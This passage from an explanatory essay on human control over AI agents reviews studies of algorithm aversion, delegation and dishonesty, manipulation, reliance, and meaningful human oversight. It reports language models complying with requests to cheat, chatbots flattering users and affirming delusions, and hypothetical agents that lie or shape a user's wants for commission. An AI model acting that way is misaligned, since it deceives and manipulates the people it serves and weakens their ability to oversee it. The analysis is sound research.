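In the first study, with 288 people, the option to change forecasts more than doubled the share who chose the model. The second study, with 816 people, varied how large a change they could make. This made little difference to the share who chose the model, which was 71% when people could move its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles and 68% when they could move them by up to 2. On average, people changed the forecasts by less than they were allowed to, moving them by 5 percentiles when the limit was 10 and by 1.3 when it was 2.

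Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the experiment with 280 people and a different task, predicting hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. They found much the same effect.

| Experiment | Chose the model when they could not change its forecasts | Chose it when they could |
|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, first study | 32% | 73–76% |
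| Dietvorst and colleagues, second study | 47% | 68–71% |
| Bohlen and colleagues | 51.1% | 73.9% |

Bohlen and colleagues also showed half their participants charts of how the model weighed each factor. Of those who saw the charts, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who did not, a difference that was not significant. Their prediction errors were also slightly smaller, but not significantly so. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and participants saw the charts only once, before they knew they would have a choice to make. The charts also showed how the model worked in general rather than the options in a particular case.

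Editing improved accuracy, but mostly because it got people to use the model. In the bicycle experiment, people who could not change the model's forecasts, including those who rejected the model, were off by an average of 128 bicycles. Those who could change the forecasts freely were off by 100. The model's own average error was about 80, so people would probably have done better still by using its forecasts unchanged. But 68 people beat the model, and 67 of them had seen its predictions, which suggests that some people can spot a model's mistakes when they see its answer.

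Fewer studies have examined control over the inputs or the method. In *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) use "process control" only for influence over how an algorithm is developed, and call the power to modify or appeal its predictions "outcome control". Here, editing a forecast counts as process control because it changes a step on the way to the result. Their follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2023), which shares its main title with the older paper on editing forecasts, tested both kinds of control. Letting people choose which algorithm to train reduced their aversion, but letting them change its inputs did not. People who could both shape the algorithm and modify its predictions were no more willing to use it than people who could do only one. The study only partly replicated the older result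 on editing, so that effect may be less dependable than the table suggests.

People may also rely on a system more because someone else controls it. In *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, 181 participants judged how well fictional applicants suited a job, with recommendations from an AI system. The four conditions differed in whether participants or a third party had some control over the system. The "weight of advice", which is usually 0 if a person ignores a recommendation and 1 if they adopt it completely, was 0.27 higher when a third party had verified the system than in the comparison group. The groups with other control measures also followed the advice more than the comparison group, but the study's abstract reports a significant difference only for verification.

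Willingness to use a system is a poor measure of how much control a person has over the process. Verification by a third party increased reliance even though it gave participants no new power over the decision. A limit of 2 percentiles gave them hardly any power, but it worked about as well as a limit of 10. Willingness to use a system may have more to do with a person's sense of control, or with trust.

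The ability to override an algorithm can also have unintended effects. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), 300 people played sellers in two-firm markets. Some could use a pricing algorithm that had learned to keep prices at the monopoly level as long as the other firm did the same. As in the forecasting studies, more sellers adopted the algorithm when they could override its prices. But sellers overrode it and undercut each other, and fewer used it as the games went on. By the last game, prices were lower in markets with the algorithm than in those without one, even where sellers who adopted it could not override its prices. The sellers lost the high profits the algorithm could have brought them, though real customers would have benefited from the lower prices.

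### Stating a goal instead of the steps

When people hand over the method entirely, they may get methods they would not have spelled out. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a well-known measure of cheating. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine, and the experimenters varied how they gave their instructions:

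- By rules: they stated which number the machine should report for each possible roll.
- By examples: they chose one of three sets of training data, which were honest, somewhat inflated or always 6.
- By goal: they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

In the first study, of 597 participants, about 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. Among those who delegated the reporting to AI, the share was about 75% when they gave it rules, 50% when they gave it examples and 15% when they gave it a goal. The second study, of 801 participants, let people choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who did were almost identical.

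Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest. To cheat by writing rules, a person has to state that a roll of 2 should become a 6. Turning a dial towards profit gets much the same result without her having to spell out the lie. The percentages are not perfectly comparable. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who turned it at random would usually have been counted as cheating. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the size of the reported rolls instead.

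Ruth gives her agent instructions in ordinary language, not with a dial. In a further study, 390 people did the same, and by their own account about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating. That is close to the rate with explicit rules and far below the rate with the dial. A written request is presumably harder to keep vague than a dial setting, although people can still write vague ones, such as "get me there whatever it takes".

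Who carried out the instructions made a larger difference. When the instructions called for full cheating, about half of the human agents refused, even though they would have earned more by complying. The language models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, overwhelmingly complied. Warnings written for the specific task reduced their compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. Those models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Even so, a human assistant who has to carry out the steps can object to them, and delegating to a machine may remove that check just as the person giving the order stops looking at the steps.

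### Whether process control matters when outcomes are good

If the agent gets Ruth to Lisbon on time every trip, at a fair price and without lying to anyone, one view is that she has no further reason to care how it does so. On this view, process control is a means of getting good results, and when the results are good without it, using it takes time and may make them worse. The bicycle experiment supports this, since people with complete freedom to edit did worse than the model's stated average. So does the finding that limiting edits to 2 percentiles satisfied people about as well as limiting them to 10. If a token amount of control is enough, people may want to feel involved more than they want to direct anything.

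The opposite answer is that the process matters for its own sake, at least sometimes. Ruth has to give a toast at the wedding. The agent could write a funnier one than she can, and her niece might even prefer it, but Ruth wants to give one she wrote herself. As with the lie to the airlines, she could write the method into the goal and ask for "a toast that I wrote", but then control over the process becomes part of the goal and is no longer just a means to it.

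People's stated preferences fit neither answer completely. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap and Bosse, 2025) reports three experiments in which 841 people compared human and algorithmic decision-makers for financial and romantic choices. The decision-makers differed in how good their results were and how much say they left to the person. Both factors affected people's preferences, and people weighed them differently in different contexts. These findings count against the idea that good results make people indifferent to the process. But preferences may be mistaken, and the value people place on the right to decide needs separate evidence.

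Even someone who cares only about results has a practical reason to keep some control over the process. An agent that has performed well may not continue to do so. Being able to stop it or take over from it requires little effort while things go well, and may be the only protection when they don't. Editing every result also offers protection, but takes more work. Ruth has little reason to want to choose the milligrams of her blood-pressure medicine herself, and her edits could do harm. But she has a very good reason to want a way to pause a change in dose until she has spoken to her doctor, provided that her previous dose continues in the meantime.

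## Control over one's own beliefs, wants and feelings

Being able to pause a dose change helps Ruth only if she knows when to do it. Suppose she feels faint two days after the dispenser raises her dose, and she asks the agent why. The agent blames the hot weather, without good evidence. She believes it and lets the new dose continue. She had the process control she needed, but a belief the agent gave her kept her from using it.

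An agent can shape what Ruth wants in much the same way. Suppose that after the wedding she plans a quiet month at home. The agent's maker earns commission on travel, and the agent sends her pictures of Lisbon on evenings when her messages suggest that she is lonely. She comes to want another trip, and the agent books it. She gets what she wants, but she would have wanted Porto if the agent had sent pictures of Porto. Her outcome control is weak because the agent did more than she did to set the goal.

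An obvious reply is that everyone's wants are shaped by outside influences. Ruth's sister, her favourite novels and forty years of advertising have shaped hers too, so influence alone can't take away her control. A more plausible test is whether she could notice the influence, weigh it up and reject it. If she knows about the commission, thinks it over and still wants to go, the trip is her own choice.

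Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that the problem would remain even if AI systems did exactly what people intended, because a system built to match results to people's wants can also do so by changing the wants. They therefore think designers should make preserving people's control over their future a separate goal, rather than assume it follows from satisfying people's intentions. In their simulations, an AI system could change people's values drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The simulated people were simple learning programs, so the results illustrate how small influences can add up, but are weak evidence of how much they do so in humans.

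"Control over internal states" could also mean control over the AI's motivations. Developers try to shape these through training, and users can influence them a little through standing instructions. This matters a great deal because it helps people control outcomes. An agent that shares Ruth's goals is more likely to get her to Lisbon when something happens that her instructions don't cover. But such an agent doesn't give her any more control over her own mind, and if Mitelut and colleagues are right, it could serve her goals faithfully and still change them.

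### Persuasion, manipulation and loss of skill

An agent can change Ruth's mind without reducing her control. If it tells her that the 14:10 through Madrid was late on nine of the last ten Saturdays, and shows her the records, it is persuading her with a reason she can check. Manipulation reduces her control by getting around her judgement or exploiting a weakness in it. For example, the agent might claim that one seat is left when there are thirty, or wait until she is tired to suggest the expensive flight. The line between persuasion and manipulation is not always clear, and Yang cites Klenk's argument that designers need to specify it. Having the final say doesn't protect Ruth from manipulation, since she may press "book" because the agent lied to her.

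Flattery is harder to classify. According to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), chatbots tend to validate what their users already believe, partly because they are trained to be helpful and engaging. It cites a finding that flattering chatbots validated users almost 50% more than other people did when judging the same situation, and that users trusted and preferred these chatbots. The format may add to the effect. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) notes that a chatbot usually gives one answer where a search engine gives a list, and rarely indicates that its answer is open to debate. Users may feel in charge because they can type whatever they like, but they see little of what the system left out.

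A person can lose a skill without any change in what they believe or want. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can't work out the route alone.

Oberman models the growing reliance in such cases. Let ε be the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, while the rest is what they would have done anyway. Each message changes it as follows:

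ε (next) = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.1, δ is 0.05 and Ruth starts with no reliance, ε is 10% after one message, about 54% after ten, and levels off at two thirds. Oberman proves that a rise in ε never improves, and may worsen, the result a person can guarantee herself whatever the adviser says, provided the adviser can recommend anything she could do.

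An adviser rewarded for approval in each round may benefit from building up reliance if the relationship lasts long enough. In Oberman's worked example, the adviser does best by simply answering if a session lasts fifteen rounds, but by cultivating reliance if it lasts sixteen. Resetting the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive, though it doesn't restore what the person has already lost. The model is deliberately crude and leaves out people who use advice to make their own plans, such as a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead. It also treats the person's unaided ability as fixed, so it omits any decline in skill, which would add to the loss.

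In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) say they think losing a skill disempowers people only when they need it to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. Their example of a harmless loss is somebody who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Ruth can safely forget how to compare fares, but if she forgets what a normal blood-pressure reading looks like, she can no longer tell whether the agent's explanation for her dizziness makes sense.

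### Evidence from real conversations

Sharma and colleagues also tried to measure how often chatbots put people at risk of this kind of loss, by studying Claude, which is made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions conflict with those values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above the environment, or draft a public comment that misstates her position.

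The study covered 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. One model screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical chats, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The ratings mostly measure the potential for disempowerment, because transcripts rarely reveal what a person truly values. The researchers also looked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as a user regretting a message the chatbot had written.

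| What the chatbot could distort | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | It confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user relies on it for moral judgements in general | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

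Mild cases were much more common, with each kind appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

Chatbots distorted beliefs mostly by agreeing with people, and seldom by making things up. In some severe cases, Claude told users that everyday coincidences proved somebody was persecuting them. Users typically asked Claude for verdicts and scripts, and rarely pushed back. In its own account of the study, Anthropic concludes that people were giving up their judgement voluntarily and Claude was obliging them. That seems fair for somebody who wants help with a text message, but less convincing for people in a crisis. Both the potential for disempowerment and signs of it were more common among more vulnerable users.

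Users' ratings were a poor guide to the problem. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that people had acted against their values, but stayed above average when people had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them. This makes sense, since people can recognise that a message didn't sound like them, but a false belief feels the same as a true one. Developers therefore can't tell whether users control their beliefs just by asking if they are satisfied.

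In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. The models changed, but the people who left ratings and what they were willing to discuss may have changed too.

The rates are rough. They come from one company's product, and one of the company's models rated the conversations. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The model also judged each conversation alone, so the rates would not capture a slow change over months. The data are a year old, which is a long time for chatbots.

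The definition also differs from control over internal states because control is an ability, while Sharma and colleagues say their definition concerns outcomes, not capacities. Ruth could weigh good evidence carefully and still reach a false belief, even though she controlled her own thinking throughout. She could also reach a true belief because an agent tricked her into it. The study is therefore more useful as evidence that chatbots can mislead people than as a measure of how much control people have lost.

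### Changing the world or oneself

Feelings raise a different problem, because people can feel better about a situation without gaining any power over it. Averill (1983), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, looks back on his influential 1973 review of research on control and stress. The review distinguished three types of control:

- Behavioural control is direct action on the environment. Ruth resets the dispenser.
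- Cognitive control is reducing uncertainty about events or giving them meaning. She learns why her dose went up and what to expect.
- Decisional control is having a choice between courses of action. She picks one of two medicines.

Averill says later research found that these types can't replace one another, and that one type can strengthen, cancel or reverse the effect of another. If the clinic takes away Ruth's choice of medicine, a better explanation may not make up for it. More control can also increase stress. Averill found that people disliked hearing this, and one reader accused him of encouraging reactionary politics. Even illusory control can relieve stress, so a company could calm its users with a button that does nothing.

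In *Changing the World and Changing the Self* (1982), the psychologists Rothbaum, Weisz and Snyder distinguished primary control, which means changing the world to suit oneself, from secondary control, which means adjusting oneself to the world. Many psychologists at the time took passivity, withdrawal and submission as signs that a person had given up on control. Rothbaum and colleagues argued that people often behave this way to keep a sense of control, which would help explain why the behaviour can be so persistent.

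They described four forms of secondary control. Ruth could expect little from her treatment so that it couldn't disappoint her (predictive control). She could trust to her luck (illusory control), or identify with a powerful doctor and share in that power (vicarious control). Or she could look for a meaning in her illness that would help her accept it (interpretive control). Vicarious control seems especially easy to get from a capable AI agent. A user may feel powerful because her agent is, even if she has very little say in what it does.

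Rothbaum and colleagues were writing about perceived control. Whether a person really controls their internal states depends on who adjusts them. If Ruth decides to check her readings once a day and stops worrying in between, she is controlling her own attention and feelings. If the agent hides the worrying readings to keep her calm, she may feel the same, but the agent is managing her feelings for her.

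*Ripples of Change*, which presents an early version of Afiouni and Pinsonneault's theory, applies the contrast to workers who delegate to AI. It defines "human-in-control" as a worker's perception of their ability to deliver the results they want in work that involves AI. A new AI system disturbs this perception, while the worker usually remains accountable for the results. How workers try to restore the perception depends on whether they trust the AI with the task and on which kind of control they use.

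| | Primary control: change the work | Secondary control: adapt to the work |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the AI with the task | Augment: combine their own work with the AI's | Delegate: let the AI do its part and enjoy the help |
| Distrusts it | Duplicate: ignore the AI's result and redo the work | Withdraw: keep a mental or physical distance from the task |

For example, a doctor who distrusts an AI's cancer diagnosis may examine the scans again from scratch. The next version of the model, in *Human-in-Control* (Afiouni and Pinsonneault, 2023), also considered how much direct control workers have over their tasks, and allowed that they might come to feel that nothing is controllable. *A Human-in-Control Model* (Afiouni and Pinsonneault, 2025) sets out the full model, which starts from whether a workplace encourages or limits delegation and whether that suits the worker. It describes four ways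 of adapting, each with its own mix of primary and secondary control. It also covers people who want to delegate to AI but aren't allowed to, and who may therefore feel deprived of control.

These papers propose theory without testing it. They are most useful for explaining why two workers with the same software can feel very differently about it. But because human-in-control is a perception, a worker can restore it without regaining any power over the results. The doctor who withdraws, for example, may feel calmer while the AI's mistakes reach more patients.

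### Where the feeling of control comes from

Psychologists call the feeling of controlling one's actions, and events through them, the *sense of agency*. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) explains one of the most influential accounts of it, the comparator model. When Ruth reaches for a light switch, her brain sends a command to her muscles and uses a copy of the command to predict what she will feel and see. It then compares the prediction with what happens. She feels that she turned on the light if the two match, but not if they differ, as when the light comes on before she touches the switch.

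On a rival account, people infer that they caused something if they thought of it just beforehand, it fits what they intended, and nothing else seems to explain it. Moore and his colleagues combine the two accounts, suggesting that the brain uses several kinds of cue and gives more weight to the more reliable ones. The debate continues, and a more recent paper, *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, argues for the claim in its title.

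All these accounts allow the feeling of control to be wrong. Moore mentions taxi drivers in St. Louis who threw dice harder when they needed high numbers, and buttons at pedestrian crossings in New York that do nothing because timers control the lights. The opposite error is a symptom of schizophrenia. Some patients feel that their own movements have nothing to do with them, and one described his fingers picking up a pen without his controlling them. Healthy people can make milder versions of both errors when they use an agent. Ruth may feel in control because she pressed "cancel", even though the booking went through. She may also feel no control over an aisle seat that the agent chose because of an instruction she has forgotten giving.

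Moore also separates the *feeling* of agency, a background sense that needs no thought, from the *judgement* of agency, a considered belief about who caused something. The two can differ when people delegate. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports two experiments in which people gave a computer an instruction and its response led to a further outcome. The experiments measured the feeling of agency using people's tendency to perceive a deliberate action and its effect as closer together in time than they are. Participants showed signs of this feeling for the computer's first response, but not for the final outcome. Yet when asked, they judged that they had caused the final outcome if it was meaningful and their instruction was specific.

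Delegation may therefore lead people to underestimate their control at first and correct themselves on reflection. Didion and colleagues conclude that designers who want users to take responsibility should prompt them to think about what they have caused. That is sensible, although the experiment used simple key presses, which are very different from an agent that works for an hour. Giving a vague instruction may also make people feel uninvolved in results they caused. If Ruth only tells the agent to "sort out Lisbon", she may feel that its mistakes have little to do with her.

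### When results improve and people feel less in control

Several experiments have found that AI can improve results while making people feel less in control. In *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten emergencies, such as a low battery or strong wind, they saw six possible actions. The AI left six, four, two or only one of these available, depending on the participant's group, and greyed out the rest. The right action was always available, so people with only one option could not choose wrongly. But they felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful than people with two or more options, and the gap grew over time.

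Their feeling was accurate, since a person with only one button has no choice. How much control people feel they have can also affect how they work. Faas and colleagues describe a case study of loan officers whose main task was to enter data and pass on an AI's decisions. Some began manipulating the data to influence those decisions. In the drone experiment, participants who had a real choice and felt more autonomous also chose more accurately, although doing well may have made them feel autonomous.

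Control can also shrink gradually. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people use a joystick to guide a robot arm towards objects. The arm's direction was a blend of two commands:

output = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command

At α = 0 the person steered the robot arm alone, and at α = 1 the robot chose the direction. As α rose, performance improved but people's sense of agency fell. Even at α = 1, the arm moved only while the person was using the joystick, which also set its speed for most of the way. Being able to stop the arm did not keep people's sense of agency from falling.

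People's sense of control may depend more on who else is involved than on how much the machine does. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025), 21 people imagined using four household robots and rated their sense of agency on a five-point scale. They rated it about 0.9 points lower with a robot that acted alone after learning from their demonstrations than with one they steered themselves. The drop was 2.0 points with a robot steered by a remote professional and 1.9 points with one that ran the manufacturer's program. The sample was small and young, and nobody used a real robot. Still, the results suggest that people can feel largely in control of a machine that acts alone if they have taught it what to do.

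In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) asked people in the United Kingdom to read descriptions of officials or AI systems handling taxes, welfare benefits and bail. When a description emphasised that AI made the service more efficient, trust in government rose but perceived control fell. Trust and perceived control both fell sharply when a description emphasised one of three risks: that nobody could understand the AI's decisions, that the government could no longer do without it, or that citizens could not challenge it.

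Most citizens never controlled how officials processed their tax returns, so using AI did not take that control away. The sharper drop when the descriptions mentioned these risks suggests instead that people may feel in control of a decision someone else makes as long as they can find out why it was made, challenge it and have a person correct it.

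## Which control responsibility requires

People can challenge a decision, or have it corrected, only if somebody answers for it. When an AI agent is involved, it can be hard to say who does. Suppose the dispenser raises Ruth's dose, and she faints on the stairs and breaks her hip. The engineers who built the agent never saw her readings. Her doctor didn't choose the new dose. The clinic bought a product that had done well in trials, and Ruth took the pill the dispenser gave her. If all these excuses hold, there is a *responsibility gap*, meaning that it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for the harm.

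*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) credits the term "responsibility gap" to Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that a manufacturer may have too little control over a machine's behaviour to be responsible for it, and that society must then ban the machine or accept the gap. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) lists four kinds of gap. In a culpability gap, nobody is to blame. In a moral or a public accountability gap, nobody can explain why the harm happened. In an active responsibility gap, nobody is in a position to prevent it. One kind of gap can occur without another. For example, an engineer might be able to explain exactly why the agent raised the dose without deserving any blame.

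Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, replies that control would matter even without such gaps, because whoever is responsible should have the control that goes with that responsibility. He also points out that somebody may be responsible even if nobody can find out who. That could easily happen if hundreds of people worked on Ruth's agent.

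People may also fill a gap by blaming the wrong person. In a *moral crumple zone*, the human nearest the system takes the blame for a failure of the whole system, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that responsibility should match a person's ability and authority to control the result. If a worker lacked the authority, information, tools or time to stop an action, one remedy is to move the responsibility to whoever has them.

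### Guidance control

To work out how much control responsibility requires, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from the philosophy of free will. In 1998 John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that a person is morally responsible for an action if she has *guidance control* over it. This has two parts:

- Whatever process leads her to act must be "moderately reason-responsive". In a wide enough range of situations, if she had strong reasons to act differently, the process would recognise them and lead her to do so.
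- The process must be her own. She has to see that her choices affect the world and that other people may fairly react to her because of them, and she needs good evidence for both beliefs.

Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may know that she ought to go outside to help an injured neighbour and still be unable to, so her behaviour does not respond to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but through a process that somebody else planted in him. By contrast, a person who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to answer for the result, because she chose a random method.

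Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the "process" beyond one person's mind to include software, devices and other people. They can do this because Fischer and Ravizza's theory doesn't require any power that only humans have, so handing a decision to a machine does not automatically end human responsibility. The two parts of guidance control then become two conditions, *tracking* and *tracing*. Both are necessary for *meaningful human control*, which is control that keeps a system responsive to human reasons and some person responsible for what it does.

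### Tracking and tracing

A system tracks a reason if a change in the reason would change the system's behavior. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take this idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and illustrate it with an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. The classifier did well on new photographs, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf because it was tracking the snow.

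An agent that sets Ruth's dose has to track both the facts and the human reasons that bear on them:

- If her reading were high only because she had just climbed the stairs, the agent would leave the dose alone.
- If her doctor decided that avoiding falls mattered more than a slightly lower reading, the agent would choose a smaller dose.

An agent can track some reasons and miss others. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing distinction between proximal reasons, which are narrow and close to the action, and distal reasons, such as plans and values. The dispenser might perfectly follow the proximal reason, to bring today's reading down, and still fail to serve the distal one, Ruth's wish to go on living safely in her own home.

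A system can track human reasons and still be bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war, because he wants the military advantage. The weapon responds to his bad reasons, and he is plainly to blame for the attack.

Tracing means that the system's actions lead back to somebody with the right understanding. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. In the same way, somebody who designs, runs or uses an AI system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. They must also understand that others may fairly hold them to account for those effects.

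At least one person must have both halves of this understanding. Suppose the engineers know that the agent ignores dizziness, but they assume doctors will watch for it and don't see Ruth's treatment as their responsibility. Her doctor accepts responsibility for the treatment but believes the agent asks about dizziness. Nobody satisfies the tracing condition, although everyone means well and each relevant fact is known to someone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar case with programmers and military commanders.

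Ruth's approval may not help. Suppose she must press "yes" before the agent can change anything, and she always does. Each message says only "Dose update recommended". The agent works from her average reading, so it would send the same message if she had fainted that morning. She doesn't connect the fainting with her pills, so she would still press "yes". Tracking fails because her approval doesn't make the dose respond to the fainting, which is the fact that matters most. Tracing fails too, because she doesn't know what the agent leaves out, and her doctor and the engineers are in the position just described.

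Both conditions can hold when nobody approves individual doses. Ruth's doctor could set a permitted range, tell the agent to stop and call her if Ruth reports feeling faint, test that it does so, and accept responsibility for the results. Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight. Before the agent starts, a person sets its rules, limits and values and specifies when it must ask. The person then inspects the agent's records and revises these instructions. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group, who would gain nothing from it if she had to approve each one.

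Baum and colleagues also propose that the person who sets these terms should bear "strict moral answerability". She would owe others an explanation when things go wrong, even if she is not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. This could ensure that someone is accountable without blaming anyone unfairly. But it is fair only if she really had that chance. Ruth's doctor did if she could test the agent for a week, but Ruth had very little chance if she clicked through a page of default settings.

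### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons a system should track, and Veluwenkamp argues that they also leave open what kind of reasons. A *motivating* reason is what moves someone to act, usually a belief together with a desire. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Ruth's blood pressure is normal but a faulty cuff leads her to believe it is high, she has a motivating reason to take more medicine. The fact that her blood pressure is normal is a normative reason not to.

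Several writers on meaningful human control describe tracking in terms of people's intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake. An addict acts on beliefs and desires like anyone else, but he can't act on the good reasons he has to stop. If guidance control is about responding to good reasons, a system under meaningful human control must track normative reasons too.

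This creates a problem for anyone who wants to use tracking to find out who is responsible. Some proponents hold that the people whose reasons a system tracks are the ones who control it and answer for it. But according to classical utilitarianism and many related theories, all moral reasons are *agent-neutral*, meaning that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If a higher dose would make Ruth fall, that is a reason against it for Ruth, her doctor and the engineers. A system that responds to this fact tracks the reasons of all of them, so tracking can't show which of them is responsible.

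Veluwenkamp offers three solutions. Defenders of the framework could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but then they would have to reject some popular moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but they would lose the support of theories like Fischer and Ravizza's. Or they could use tracking only to check that the system responds to the right reasons, and use tracing to determine who is responsible. He prefers the last option, which seems to have the fewest drawbacks, since tracing already identifies people by what they understand about the system and their own role.

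Under this solution, an agent need not overrule everybody around it in the name of good reasons, because what people want can itself be a normative reason. If Ruth understands the risks and would rather feel a little dizzy than have a higher chance of a stroke, her doctor and the agent should take that into account.

Even a full list of the right reasons may not settle what to do. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) draws on theories of value and rational choice to argue that this is a critical gap in the framework. For example, a lower risk of stroke favours the higher dose, while better balance favours the lower one. An agent might respond to both reasons without either choice being clearly right. Someone would still have to choose, and tracking alone doesn't determine who.

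### One phrase with several meanings

A more basic objection is that "meaningful human control" has no single meaning. "Meaningful" can describe the control, which requires enough time and information, or the human, who needs the right qualifications. It can also refer to the parts of life that people should keep for themselves. The human could be a designer, an operator, a patient or a government. They might control the training data, the system's actions, or whether anyone uses AI for the task.

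Some of these meanings conflict. If Ruth has meaningful control over the dose, she must be able to refuse one her doctor thinks she needs, but if the doctor has that control, she can't have the last word. In the debate about weapons, where the phrase began, some writers require an operator to decide on each attack, while others think careful planning can be enough.

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) responds to these diverging uses by proposing common principles for putting the idea into practice. *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (Davidovic, 2025) argues that people can exert such control in various ways and that policy needs a careful taxonomy of them. Some variation is deliberate in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, because the relevant people, reasons and degree of responsiveness depend on the context. For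 example, a robot in healthcare should respond more to a user's distress than one in a shop.

These replies save the idea, but not a rule that only requires meaningful human control. The rule must also specify who should have the control, over what, and for what purpose. Otherwise, the clinic can claim to comply because Ruth presses "yes".

### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions. Each condition relates differently to the three kinds of control.

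| Condition | What the overseer needs | How Ruth's doctor could lack it | Related kind of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | Her "pause" button doesn't reach the dispenser | Process control, or some outcome control if she can only limit the harm |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation and of what would help | The agent's summary leaves out dizziness | Process and outcome control both depend on it; false beliefs may also mean less control over internal states |
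| Self-control | The ability to choose an available action and carry it out | She is too exhausted to concentrate | Control over internal states |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce risks while giving other interests due weight | She cares only about keeping the agent running | None, since she can control her own wants and still want the wrong thing |

Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions are enough for moral responsibility, and sum up their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". A doctor who sees that a dose is dangerous and could easily stop it, but deliberately doesn't, is fully responsible but ineffective. A doctor whose "pause" button is broken has what they call a pseudo-option, because she seems able to influence the system but can't make a relevant difference.

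On this view, responsibility requires less process control than one might expect. Ruth's doctor needn't choose the dose or approve each change, as long as she can intervene where it matters. She also doesn't need full outcome control, since she can be responsible for failing to prevent a harm even if her intervention might not have worked. But she does need some control over her internal states, which people often forget when they add a human to a process. If she can't keep her attention on the task, or the agent has misled her about what it does, her signature is very weak evidence that she is responsible.

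The account is incomplete without tracing. Suppose the doctor skipped the training and so doesn't know that the agent ignores dizziness. She lacks epistemic access when the dose changes, so by Sterz and colleagues' definition she is not responsible for stopping the change at that moment. She may still be responsible for the harm, because it traces back to her earlier decision to skip the training.

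Making overseers accountable can help or hinder them. Sterz and colleagues expect people who know they must justify their decisions to pay more attention. But if a doctor has to file a report every time she overrides the agent, and fears that she can't explain herself well enough, she may stop overriding it even when she should.

### Preventing harm and reviewing it afterwards

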